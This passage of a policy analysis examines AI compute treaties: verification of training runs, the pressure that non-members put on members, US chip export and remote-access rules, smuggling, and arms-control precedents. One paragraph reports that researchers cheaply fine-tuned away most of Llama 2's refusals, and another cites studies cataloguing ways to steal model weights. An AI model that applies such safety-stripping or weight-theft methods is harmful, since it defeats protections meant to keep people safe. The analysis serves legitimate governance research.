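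Daley thinks the bargain makes sense only if both states expect development to continue, neither expects a small lead to turn into a lasting monopoly, and the harm from emergency responses to a surprise outweighs the benefit of keeping secrets. If a lead in AI could be decisive, the leading state would lose by giving warning. Trump reasoned roughly this way in September, when he said that the United States was at least a year ahead and that a leader does not open up its work to others, according to CBS News. A Chinese government that expected to catch up might reach the same conclusion later.

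Warning also has to come before training ends, because the owner of a finished model could copy it many times before inspectors found it. On the assumptions used above, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. If the secretariat took 60 days to notice an undeclared run, raise it with the other side and gain access, it would arrive a month after the run ended. A run of 10^27 FLOP on the same chips would still have about 230 days left. Daley therefore wants evidence while training is in progress and a rapid procedure for challenges.

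He acknowledges that inspected states would restrict access to protect their secrets, and that the gaps in the evidence would give domestic opponents a reason to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks would need more access, which would revive the fear of spying. AI could speed up this cycle, because software that finds a hidden training run can also infer a laboratory's schedule from routine records. A state would have to consider what a rival might extract from today's data with tools that do not exist yet.

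Daley's main remedy is to make these arguments testable. Experts from both countries would test monitoring systems before negotiators fixed their positions, measuring what the systems detected, how quickly, and what information they leaked. A trusted panel would keep the methods secret but release the conclusions and the range of uncertainty. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later used. AI is changing too fast for a process that long, so Daley suggests short cycles, starting with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones.

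A warning agreement would require less of both governments than a cap, which makes it a more plausible next step after the incident channel. It would also force them to build much of what a cap would need, including chip inventories, reporting laws and a joint secretariat. Verification would have to be nearly as good as under a cap. A state that can legally exceed the threshold by declaring a run has less reason to hide one, but it would most want to hide the runs that matter most to its rival.

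### Clean inspections that miss cheating

A clean inspection creates false confidence when members overestimate how often inspections catch cheating. Suppose they believe an inspection catches 80% of cheating, but it catches only 30%. After one clean result, they put the chance of cheating at 5% when it should be about 16%. After two, they put it at 1% when it should be about 12%. Each clean result makes them underestimate the risk by a larger factor.

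Repeated inspections can also be less useful than they seem. If inspectors miss 70% of cheating because it is hidden somewhere they never go, returning to the same places will not find it. The chance of cheating would stay near 16% after ten clean reports, whereas independent inspections would have cut it to about 1%. Members can reduce this error by varying the sites and methods they use. They can also have their own team try to defeat the system, and use the results to set the assumed detection rate.

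Evidence of a possible treaty violation can remain ambiguous for decades. In September 1979, a Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the southern oceans, of the kind an atmospheric nuclear explosion produces. A White House panel thought the signal might have another cause, while many intelligence analysts believed it was a test. Suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa, both members of the Partial Test Ban Treaty. No government has proved what happened, even though the treaty banned the kind of explosion that national technical means were supposed to detect best.

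Even an accurate finding of compliance may mislead. As algorithms improve, a member can stay under a compute cap, pass every inspection, and still train a model far more capable than the negotiators expected.

### A non-member's advance

A member ultimately wants to know whether anyone is building a dangerous model. Suppose it is 95% confident that its partner is staying within the cap but sees a 30% chance that a non-member is training above it. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both states are within the cap is 66.5%. Perfect verification of the partner would raise that only to 70%.

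The two risks are probably linked. If a non-member pulls ahead, each member has more reason to cheat, and each knows the other does too. Suppose the news raises one member's suspicion of its partner from 20% to 50%. An inspection that finds no violations, which would have lowered that suspicion to 5% before the news, would now lower it only to about 17%. A member that would leave if its suspicion stayed above 10% after an inspection would therefore have stayed before the news but would leave after it, even if its partner had not cheated.

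Something similar happened before the 1963 treaty. France first tested a nuclear weapon in 1960, while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had informally paused their own tests. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, it cited the French tests and argued that the Western allies could benefit from them. This was at least partly a pretext, since the Soviet Union also wanted to test new weapons and was in a confrontation over Berlin. But the French tests gave it a public justification, which inspections of the three participants could not have prevented.

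The Partial Test Ban Treaty survived repeated nuclear tests by France and China, which had not joined. Its members had far larger arsenals and could continue to develop weapons underground, so tests in the Pacific or at China's Lop Nur site did not force them to choose between the treaty and their security. A cap on compute would leave members no similar way to keep up if it stopped them from training at the level a non-member had reached. If an agreement only required members to give warning of large training runs, they could respond with larger runs of their own and declare them. They could then keep up without cheating, but the agreement would do nothing to slow the race.

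## Slowing the spread of frontier AI to non-members

A non-member's progress can drive members out of a treaty even when every member complies, so members have a reason to slow that progress as well as monitor it. They can deny the non-member the equipment, materials or knowledge it needs. They can threaten penalties, so that it expects to lose more than it gains. Or they can reassure it by removing its reasons for wanting the capability, for example with a security guarantee or a share of the benefits.

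Each method acts on a different part of the same calculation. A government that weighs gains against losses will start a programme if:

chance of success × value of the capability > cost of the programme + chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

Denial lowers a government's chance of getting a capability and raises the cost. Threats increase the expected penalty, and reassurance reduces the capability's value to the government. Suppose a government values a capability at 100, has a 50% chance of getting it, would spend 20, and sees a 50% chance of a penalty worth 40. Its expected gain is 50 and its expected loss is 40 (20 in spending plus an expected penalty of 20), so it goes ahead. If suppliers stop selling to it and its chance of success falls to 30%, its expected gain falls to 30 and it gives up. But if a rival then gets the capability and the government comes to value it at 200, the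 expected gain rises to 60 and the government starts again, even though suppliers still refuse to sell to it.

Security guarantees would probably be less effective at persuading governments to forgo frontier AI than to forgo nuclear weapons. An ally's promise of protection can replace much of the value of nuclear weapons, because they generate no commercial revenue. Frontier AI is also a commercial product, and a security guarantee doesn't replace the revenue a government might want from it.

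### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and has 191 members. The five recognised nuclear powers promise not to pass on their weapons, and members may supply nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only under international inspection. Members without nuclear weapons accept inspections, which reassure their neighbours that they are keeping their promise not to build any. They also gain access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty sets no penalties, so members have to agree on them case by case, often in the UN Security Council.

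*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s, and only nine have them today. But Kennedy's guess is a weak basis for comparison, because it could have been wrong even without the treaty.

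The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the standard example of supplier controls. Seven exporting countries formed it after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. India had rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory. Participants agree on lists of sensitive goods, and each government enforces them through its own export licences. Buyers have no vote and make no commitments to the group. The guidelines are not legally binding and the group decides by consensus, so the controls depend on suppliers' willingness to maintain them. In 2008 the group exempted India at American urging. China joined in 2004 but kept supplying reactors to Pakistan, arguing that it had agreed to do so before joining.

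The states that got the bomb outside these rules did so in different ways:

- Israel built its Dimona reactor with French help from the late 1950s, before either the treaty or the suppliers' group existed. Denial came too late, and in 1969 the United States stopped pressing Israel to join the treaty.
- Pakistan began its programme after losing a war to India in 1971 and accelerated it after India's test. France withdrew from a contract for a plutonium plant in 1978 under American pressure. By then Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who had worked for a Dutch contractor, had brought home designs for uranium centrifuges, and Pakistan bought many of the parts from European companies. The United States cut off aid in 1979 but restored it when it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998.
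- North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, which Scher and colleagues concede were not enough to stop it.

In each case the government believed its survival was at stake, and no outside power was willing or able to remove that fear. Denial slowed Pakistan down and forced it to spend more, but did not change its goal.

Penalties have worked better against states that depended on the power making the threat. South Korea and Taiwan both gave up weapons programmes after the United States put their military protection in question. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that sanctions look ineffective because vulnerable states give in before anyone imposes them. The states that face sanctions are mostly those that had already decided to endure them.

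### Did the treaty change anyone's mind?

A similar problem makes the treaty's own effect hard to measure. States choose whether to join, and many members may never have wanted the bomb. Imagine 120 states, of which 100 have no interest in nuclear weapons and 20 are tempted. Ninety-five of the uninterested states join a treaty, along with ten of the tempted ones. Half of the tempted states start a weapons programme whether or not they have joined, so the treaty has no effect at all. The raw figures would still make it look like a great success:

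| | States | States that start a programme | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 105 | 5 | 5% |
| Non-members | 15 | 5 | 33% |

*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) tries to correct for this by estimating each state's readiness to join treaties from its record of joining other agreements, then adjusting for it when comparing members with non-members. States that had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Few states have ever started a nuclear weapons programme, so the direction of this result is more trustworthy than its estimated size. The correction may also be incomplete, because a state that readily signs agreements can still want nuclear weapons.

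Other researchers disagree. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites Fuhrmann and Lupu's summary of 13 quantitative studies. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Almost every state is now a member, which also leaves few non-members for comparison.

*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005) argues that a treaty can attract states already inclined to comply and also restrain them once they have joined, so evidence of selection does not prove that a treaty is useless. A government's preferences may change after it signs, but by then it has inspectors in its facilities and officials whose job is to keep the agreement. The nuclear treaty probably had most of its effect on undecided states, and little on states with a strong motive to build weapons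 and no ally to protect them. The number of members would be a poor measure of a compute treaty's success, since most states have no frontier developer to restrain.

### MIRI's measures against non-members

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, members would by default approve sales of AI chips to each other and refuse sales to non-members. Every transfer of chip-making equipment, even between members, would need the consent of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues want this stricter rule because AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory can produce them for many. Without it, a state could join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

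Non-members could buy other advanced chips only if the treaty's technical body authorised and tracked the sale. The draft defines advanced chips as those made on a 28-nanometre or finer process. Many phones and cars contain such chips, so this clause would give members influence over trade well beyond AI.

The draft does not ban renting compute to non-members. Their companies could use chips in a member state, where inspectors would check for prohibited training. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could later cut off rentals, or even online access to AI models, if monitoring proved insufficient.

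The research restrictions would also apply to members' citizens and companies abroad. The MIRI Technical Governance Team explains that members and their citizens could not fund, host, supervise, teach or equip banned research anywhere. A researcher who moved to a non-member state to continue such research would risk arrest. The team also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, partly so that a non-member would have to offer more to hire them.

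The team expects a non-member's stock of useful chips to shrink as they fail and become obsolete. The number of working chips may fall, but each can do more as the compute needed for a given capability falls. Suppose a non-member has 100,000 H100s, loses 20% of them each year and can't replace any. After three years it has about 51,000. If the compute needed for a given capability has fallen threefold a year, those chips can do what about 1.4 million could have done at the start. The team thinks a state with few chips would need many years of research to cancel the coalition's advantage. This is plausible if the treaty slows research worldwide, but much less so if discoveries continue at the recent rate.

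If denial fails, members would normally begin with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. After that, the draft authorises "protective actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A member could act alone if it had credible evidence that a state was building superintelligence or was about to try. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the member would have to state publicly what it was attacking, why, and when it would stop. The draft forbids annexation and regime change. Other members would agree not to treat the action as aggression or retaliate for it.

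These powers are much broader than they first appear, because the draft assumes that any unauthorised AI development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. Its ban begins at 10^24 FLOP, which a site with 80 H100s could reach in a year. On a literal reading, members could target a non-member for training a model less capable than many already available, even though the non-member had never accepted the limit. The proportionality requirement should prevent a strike in such a case, but each member would initially judge for itself whether a strike was proportionate.

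### Objections to coercing states that never consented

A treaty can't remove a non-member's rights under international law. The UN Charter forbids force against another state unless the Security Council authorises it or it is self-defence. Article 51 recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and even governments that read it broadly usually require an attack to be imminent. A training run is not an armed attack, and nobody can reliably say when a run would become dangerous. Members could not make a strike on a non-member lawful by agreeing among themselves that it was, because Article 103 gives the Charter priority over other treaties.

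Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These show that states sometimes act this way, but not that doing so is legal. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Iran and Iraq had also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted its inspections, so the case for enforcing the rules against them was stronger than it would be against a state that had made no such commitments.

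MIRI's main reply is that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Scher and colleagues compare the danger of a single non-member building it to a mass thermonuclear exchange, and argue that states may have to act in self-defence before such a threat exists. If they are right about the danger, waiting for an armed attack would make no sense. But governments that share this belief have a strong reason to join the treaty, so the states most likely to face protective actions are those that reject this belief. Those states may see the treaty as a way for two superpowers to keep a monopoly.

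An attack could also escalate, since the target might have nuclear weapons or an ally that does. Even when members have located a data centre, they might be wrong about whether it is training a model or serving customers. And an attack can strengthen the motive it was meant to overcome. *Revisiting Osirak* (Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) concluded that the Israeli strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor led Iraq to start a covert nuclear weapons programme.

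Scher and colleagues answer that states would consider force in such a crisis whatever a treaty said. They argue that written conditions help deterrence by making the threat clearer, and also make abuse harder. They also expect that members could shut down most data centres without much collateral damage. These are reasonable points in favour of explicit limits, but the proposed review is weak. It would happen after the action, and because the governing council needs consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. The *If Anyone Builds It* version of the article would add a report to a conference of all members, which might at least embarrass an offender.

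The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that partial membership may require increasingly invasive and destabilising countermeasures, and that states with their own chips may abandon the treaty and join the race if they doubt that anyone can stop a non-member. Deterrence would then fail when it was most needed.

### The American chip controls

Governments already deny AI hardware to rivals without a treaty. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. The Netherlands has kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019. In 2023, the Netherlands and Japan added licence requirements for other advanced equipment. In 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to its list of restricted buyers.

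Allies participate partly by choice and partly because the United States claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology. This authority allows it to restrict sales of South Korean memory chips to China. The allies could have used the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group with 42 members, but Russia belongs to it and can block changes.

These measures are supplier controls, like those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and differ from a compute treaty in several ways:

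| | US-led chip controls | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts obligations | Exporters and cooperating governments | All members |
| What the suppliers give up | Some sales | Some sales and their own large training runs |
| China's position | Main target | Joint leader with the United States |
| Who can change the rules | Each exporting government | The governing council, by consensus |

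A government can drop export controls whenever its priorities change. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more capable chip than the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require the United States to presume approval for chip sales to China once both had joined, which would remove the basis for most current chip restrictions. The United States could still block sales of chip-making equipment.

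### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until recently, Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips could often rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers. A 2023 US rule restricted exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether this covered chips that a foreign data centre rented out.

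The US Commerce Department's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) took effect on 19 November 2026, the day of the Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule therefore covers who uses the chips as well as where they are. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

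National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 rates 15,824, so the limit is about 758 H100s. On the assumptions used earlier, these would take 38 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The rule should obstruct frontier training, but not a run at the lowest proposed ban threshold. A company could rent slightly less than the limit from each of several data centres, but the rule counts them together if they share resources or workloads.

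The rule also applies to chips that exporters have already delivered. If a data centre later starts to provide significant compute to a covered company, it needs a licence. Data centres already doing so have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping.

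To reduce smuggling, the rule requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with preapproved entities exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security is also considering import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. These countries have not agreed to limit China's access to compute, so the rule raises a milder form of the consent problem in MIRI's draft.

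The legal basis for the new US rule on remote access to advanced AI chips is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it this authority, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. It now maintains that the 2023 rule already covered rentals. China's foreign and commerce ministries both oppose the new rule (Global Times, 2026), and their opposition could make cooperation on a treaty harder.

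### Smuggling and China's own chips

Smuggling has weakened the controls but not defeated them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, about 3% of all AI compute sold worldwide by then. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Prosecutions have covered only a fraction of this. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, or roughly 5,000 H100s at $30,000 each.

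A small share of the world's chips can still be dangerous. A developer that put all 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in a single cluster could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 44 days. Smuggled chips probably end up with many buyers, but 1% of them would be enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in the same time.

Critics object that denial also speeds up China's own chipmaking by giving its manufacturers a protected market. Production estimates offer some support for this. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. The two sources imply different totals for 2025, but the 2026 plan would be rapid growth from either one.

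However, some of that growth came from foreign parts. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits) for Huawei's Ascend chips, after intermediaries hid the real buyer. Each Ascend 910C contains two dies, so this stock could supply about a million 910Cs. Huawei had also stockpiled foreign memory. As these supplies run out, its output will depend more on what Chinese factories can make without foreign memory or the best equipment.

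China's drive for self-sufficiency also started before the controls, and the country set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014. When the United States again allowed Nvidia to sell its less powerful H20 chip in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. This suggests that lifting the controls would not make China abandon domestic production, though better foreign chips might still take customers from Huawei.

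Denying China only finished chips increases demand for Chinese ones, while denying it chipmaking equipment limits how many it can make. So far the limit on supply seems to have had the stronger effect. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that denial has already backfired. Huawei might have produced even less without the controls, though, and nobody can observe that alternative.

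The long-run result depends on growth rates. Suppose Nvidia's output of AI compute doubles every nine months and Huawei starts at 4% of it. If Huawei's output triples each year, it would reach half of Nvidia's in about 14 years. If it grows fivefold each year, it would get there in less than four. The 2025–2026 estimates suggest two- to threefold growth in the number of chips, which would leave Huawei far behind unless each chip also improved quickly.

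Export controls can preserve an American lead and still leave China able to train models that a treaty would ban. A 910C has about 80% of an H100's rated speed, so 600,000 of them equal about 480,000 H100s. Together they could reach 10^27 FLOP in two months. Preventing such training would require China to join the treaty.

### How model weights escape chip controls

Denying a state chips makes it harder for that state to train a new model, but does much less to stop it from running one that someone else has trained. A trained model is a file of weights. The largest open models are roughly one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. The owner may not notice a theft because it still has its own copy, and inspectors cannot count the copies that exist.

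Control is much weaker at this stage than it was over Pakistan's use of stolen centrifuge designs. After Khan brought back the drawings, Pakistan still spent years buying parts, building centrifuges and enriching uranium, and suppliers had chances to interfere throughout. Someone who obtains model weights already has the finished product, and an operator with 16 H100s could start using a one-terabyte model the same day.

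Developers release some weights deliberately, but others are leaked or stolen. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. A determined state could obtain weights in many other ways. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways to steal an AI developer's weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building. They concluded that companies could not yet protect themselves against the most capable states without government help.

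Safety measures built into a model offer little protection once its weights are released or stolen. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed most of the refusals from the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. They used one graphics chip, which is far below any threshold in the treaty proposals.

The United States has also moved away from controlling the export of weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of the largest models. The US government never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule formally removes that control, according to Holland & Knight. American controls now focus on the hardware and its use.

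Chip controls still limit how many copies of a model a non-member can run. If each copy needs 16 H100s, 1,600 chips could run 100 copies and 1.6 million could run 100,000. This limit matters for a state that wants to automate much of its economy or run many AI researchers, but much less for a group that needs one capable model to plan a cyberattack.

Members can require better security at their own laboratories and forbid the release of models above some level of capability, although these rules would not bind a non-member's developers. Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them, because controlling inference afterwards would require much more invasive measures. Stopping them before training is a reason to set a low cap for members. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, members could legally train models far beyond what most non-members could produce, and one successful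 theft would give a non-member such a model even if it lacked the chips to train one.

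## The effect of leaving out a rival power

Export controls and better security can slow a non-member, but a rival power with its own chips and laboratories would keep training. The main argument against partial limits is that such a rival would overtake the members:

1. The members slow down.
2. The rival does not.
3. The rival can catch up with the members and pass them.
4. Being overtaken is worse for the members than continuing to race.
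5. So the treaty harms its members.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wants a treaty, describes the same worry and adds that it may stop countries from joining at all. In most published work, the United States is the member and China is the rival. China could make the same argument about a treaty that left out the United States, but China would start from behind. So would a coalition without either superpower.

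### How much members slow down

A freeze at 10^24 FLOP would end frontier training in member states, but a treaty could also contain much milder measures that would delay members by less than their lead. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, suggests one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants a law that would stop developers, for an initial 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones.

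*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept to it throughout. Anthropic has also postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, but Lifland expects this to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

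A country with a seven-month lead could probably adopt any of these measures and stay ahead, but they would do little to reduce the danger. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so this objection to the argument holds only for fairly weak treaties.

### Whether the rival keeps its pace

A country that trails in AI makes some of its progress by drawing on the leader's work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another. Chinese laboratories distil American models, copy methods that American laboratories have already proven, and buy training data more cheaply a few months after its release. Some also benefit from stolen secrets. If American developers slowed down, Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*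 makes the same point about distillation and theft.

ChinaTalk gives an example in which drafting, or learning from American models, gains China about six months of progress. If American laboratories held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap between the two countries might hardly change.

This is a good objection to the assumption that China would continue at full speed, but it applies less well to a freeze, because the last models trained beforehand would still exist and a rival could keep learning from them until it caught up. American companies are also trying to end distillation, with or without a treaty. Anthropic reports early evidence that its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, China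 will already have lost much of this help, so an American slowdown would take away less.

Chinese developers' own discoveries might also make up for the lost help. Brookings says a shortage of chips has pushed them towards algorithmic and engineering solutions. ChinaTalk doubts that this gives them an advantage, because laboratories with more compute can run more experiments. Members could slow China further by denying it chips, although its own chip production would limit the effect.

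### The timing of a catch-up

Let *g* be the number of months by which the rival trails, and *r* its pace after the treaty as a fraction of its former pace. If members freeze their frontier and the rival had been moving as fast as they were, then:

months until the rival reaches the frozen frontier = g ÷ r

A rival six months behind would reach the leader's current position in six months at full pace, or in 12 months at half speed.

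MIRI's estimates fit this formula with *r* equal to 1. As noted earlier, Scher and colleagues think an American pause alone would buy about six months, and a US–China pause without global enforcement a couple of years. They add that nobody knows how far superintelligence is from the current frontier. That distance makes a difference only if the rival slows down. Suppose a dangerous capability lies *D* months beyond the frontier at the old pace. Without a treaty, members would reach it in *D* months. Under a freeze, the rival would have to cover both its lag and the remaining distance, so the treaty would delay the capability by:

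delay = (g + D) ÷ r − D

When *r* is 1, the two *D*s cancel and the delay is *g*. The table uses a rival six months behind and a danger 24 months beyond the frontier.

| Rival's pace (*r*) | Reaches the frozen frontier after | Reaches the danger after | Delay compared with no treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| 0.75 | 8 months | 40 months | 16 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 60 months | 36 months |

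If the rival continues at full speed, a freeze therefore causes a delay only as long as the freezing side's lead, and the rival gets there first. Halving the rival's pace makes the delay six times as long in this example.

Catching up is easier than pulling ahead, because the rival would have nobody to copy once it reached the frozen frontier. This is the best objection to the claim that the rival would overtake the members. If it slowed to half pace at the frontier, it would reach dangerous capabilities after 54 months, instead of the 30 it would take at full pace throughout. However, it might speed up if AI began to automate its research, and members that never lifted the freeze would eventually fall behind a rival advancing at any pace.

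### Estimates of the American lead

Published estimates of *g* range from about six months to two years, partly because they measure different things. ChinaTalk reports estimates by Epoch AI and the Institute for Progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* bases its estimate on compute. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view, and CBS News quotes President Trump's.

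| Estimate | American lead | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, in ChinaTalk | About 7 months on average | Public release dates of comparable models |
| Institute for Progress, in ChinaTalk | About 13 months, or 6.5 after distillation | The lead that 16 times as much compute should produce |
| Astral Codex Ten | 1–2 years | The value of a tenfold advantage in compute |
| Amodei, in Freedom Bunker | Rarely more than 6–12 months | American frontier laboratories against Chinese models |
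| Trump, in CBS News | At least a year, perhaps 18 months or two years | Not specified |

Release dates probably understate the lead, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to account for this. Compute-based estimates describe how far ahead the United States would be if each side had to rely on its own resources, so they apply if members have stopped the leaks. The release-date estimate is better suited to present conditions.

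Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models and says the democracies have a substantial lead in it. An advantage in compute also lasts longer than one might expect, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months and the lead grows with the logarithm of the ratio, an eightfold advantage is worth almost 10 months and a fourfold advantage 6.5 months. On those assumptions, American laboratories could give up half their compute and lose only about three months of the lead that compute provides. A fixed cap on training would set them back much more, since it would stop them at one level however many chips they had.

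### Whether being overtaken is worse than racing

Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, quote Amodei's warning that the United States and other countries would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead in AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted this danger more than shown it. He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too.

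The danger of losing control of AI makes the comparison harder, since members could suffer from a disaster whoever caused it. A treaty is better for its members than racing if:

fall in the chance of catastrophe × harm of a catastrophe > rise in the chance of being overtaken × harm of being overtaken

Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm and a treaty would make it five percentage points less likely, reducing expected harm by 5 units. Suppose the treaty would also make its members 30 points more likely to be overtaken by the rival left out of it. If being overtaken did 20 units of harm, the treaty would add 6 units of expected harm, and prospective members should race instead of signing. If being overtaken did only 10 units of harm, the treaty would add 3, and they should sign. Much of the disagreement over partial treaties is about the size of these probabilities and harms, and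 nobody has good evidence for any of them.

A treaty without the main rival could make a catastrophe more likely. The MIRI team accepts that partial membership raises this risk, because the most cautious states slow down while reckless ones race ahead. If the added risk outweighed the benefit of the extra time, the treaty would fail this test even for members that did not mind being overtaken. Fear of superintelligence is therefore a much better argument for including China than for going ahead without it.

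### The INF Treaty and China's missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty lasted three decades without including China, a growing power. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but not missiles on ships or aircraft. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

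Besides using satellites to verify compliance, each country declared how many missiles it had and where they were. Inspectors checked the declarations, watched the destruction of the missiles and visited former bases at short notice. Each side could also keep permanent monitors outside one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The inspections ended in 2001, after which each government relied mainly on its own intelligence.

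China never joined the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and built large numbers of the missiles it banned. In April 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, told the Senate that China had more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles, and that about 95% of them would have violated the treaty if China had been a member. China had overtaken the members in a class of weapon they had given up. Yet the United States stayed in the treaty for 31 years. It could still launch missiles from ships and aircraft, so China's lead in land-based missiles did it limited harm.

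Members bound by a cap on training might also be able to partly make up for the lost training by running more copies of permitted models. The country with the most chips could still run the most copies, though this would help less if the rival's models were much better.

The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 2 August 2019 after a dispute with Russia. In 2014 it accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned, and by 2017 American officials said that Russia had deployed it. Russia denied the charge and claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. When President Trump announced in October 2018 that he would withdraw, he mentioned both Russia's violations and China's freedom to build missiles that the treaty banned.

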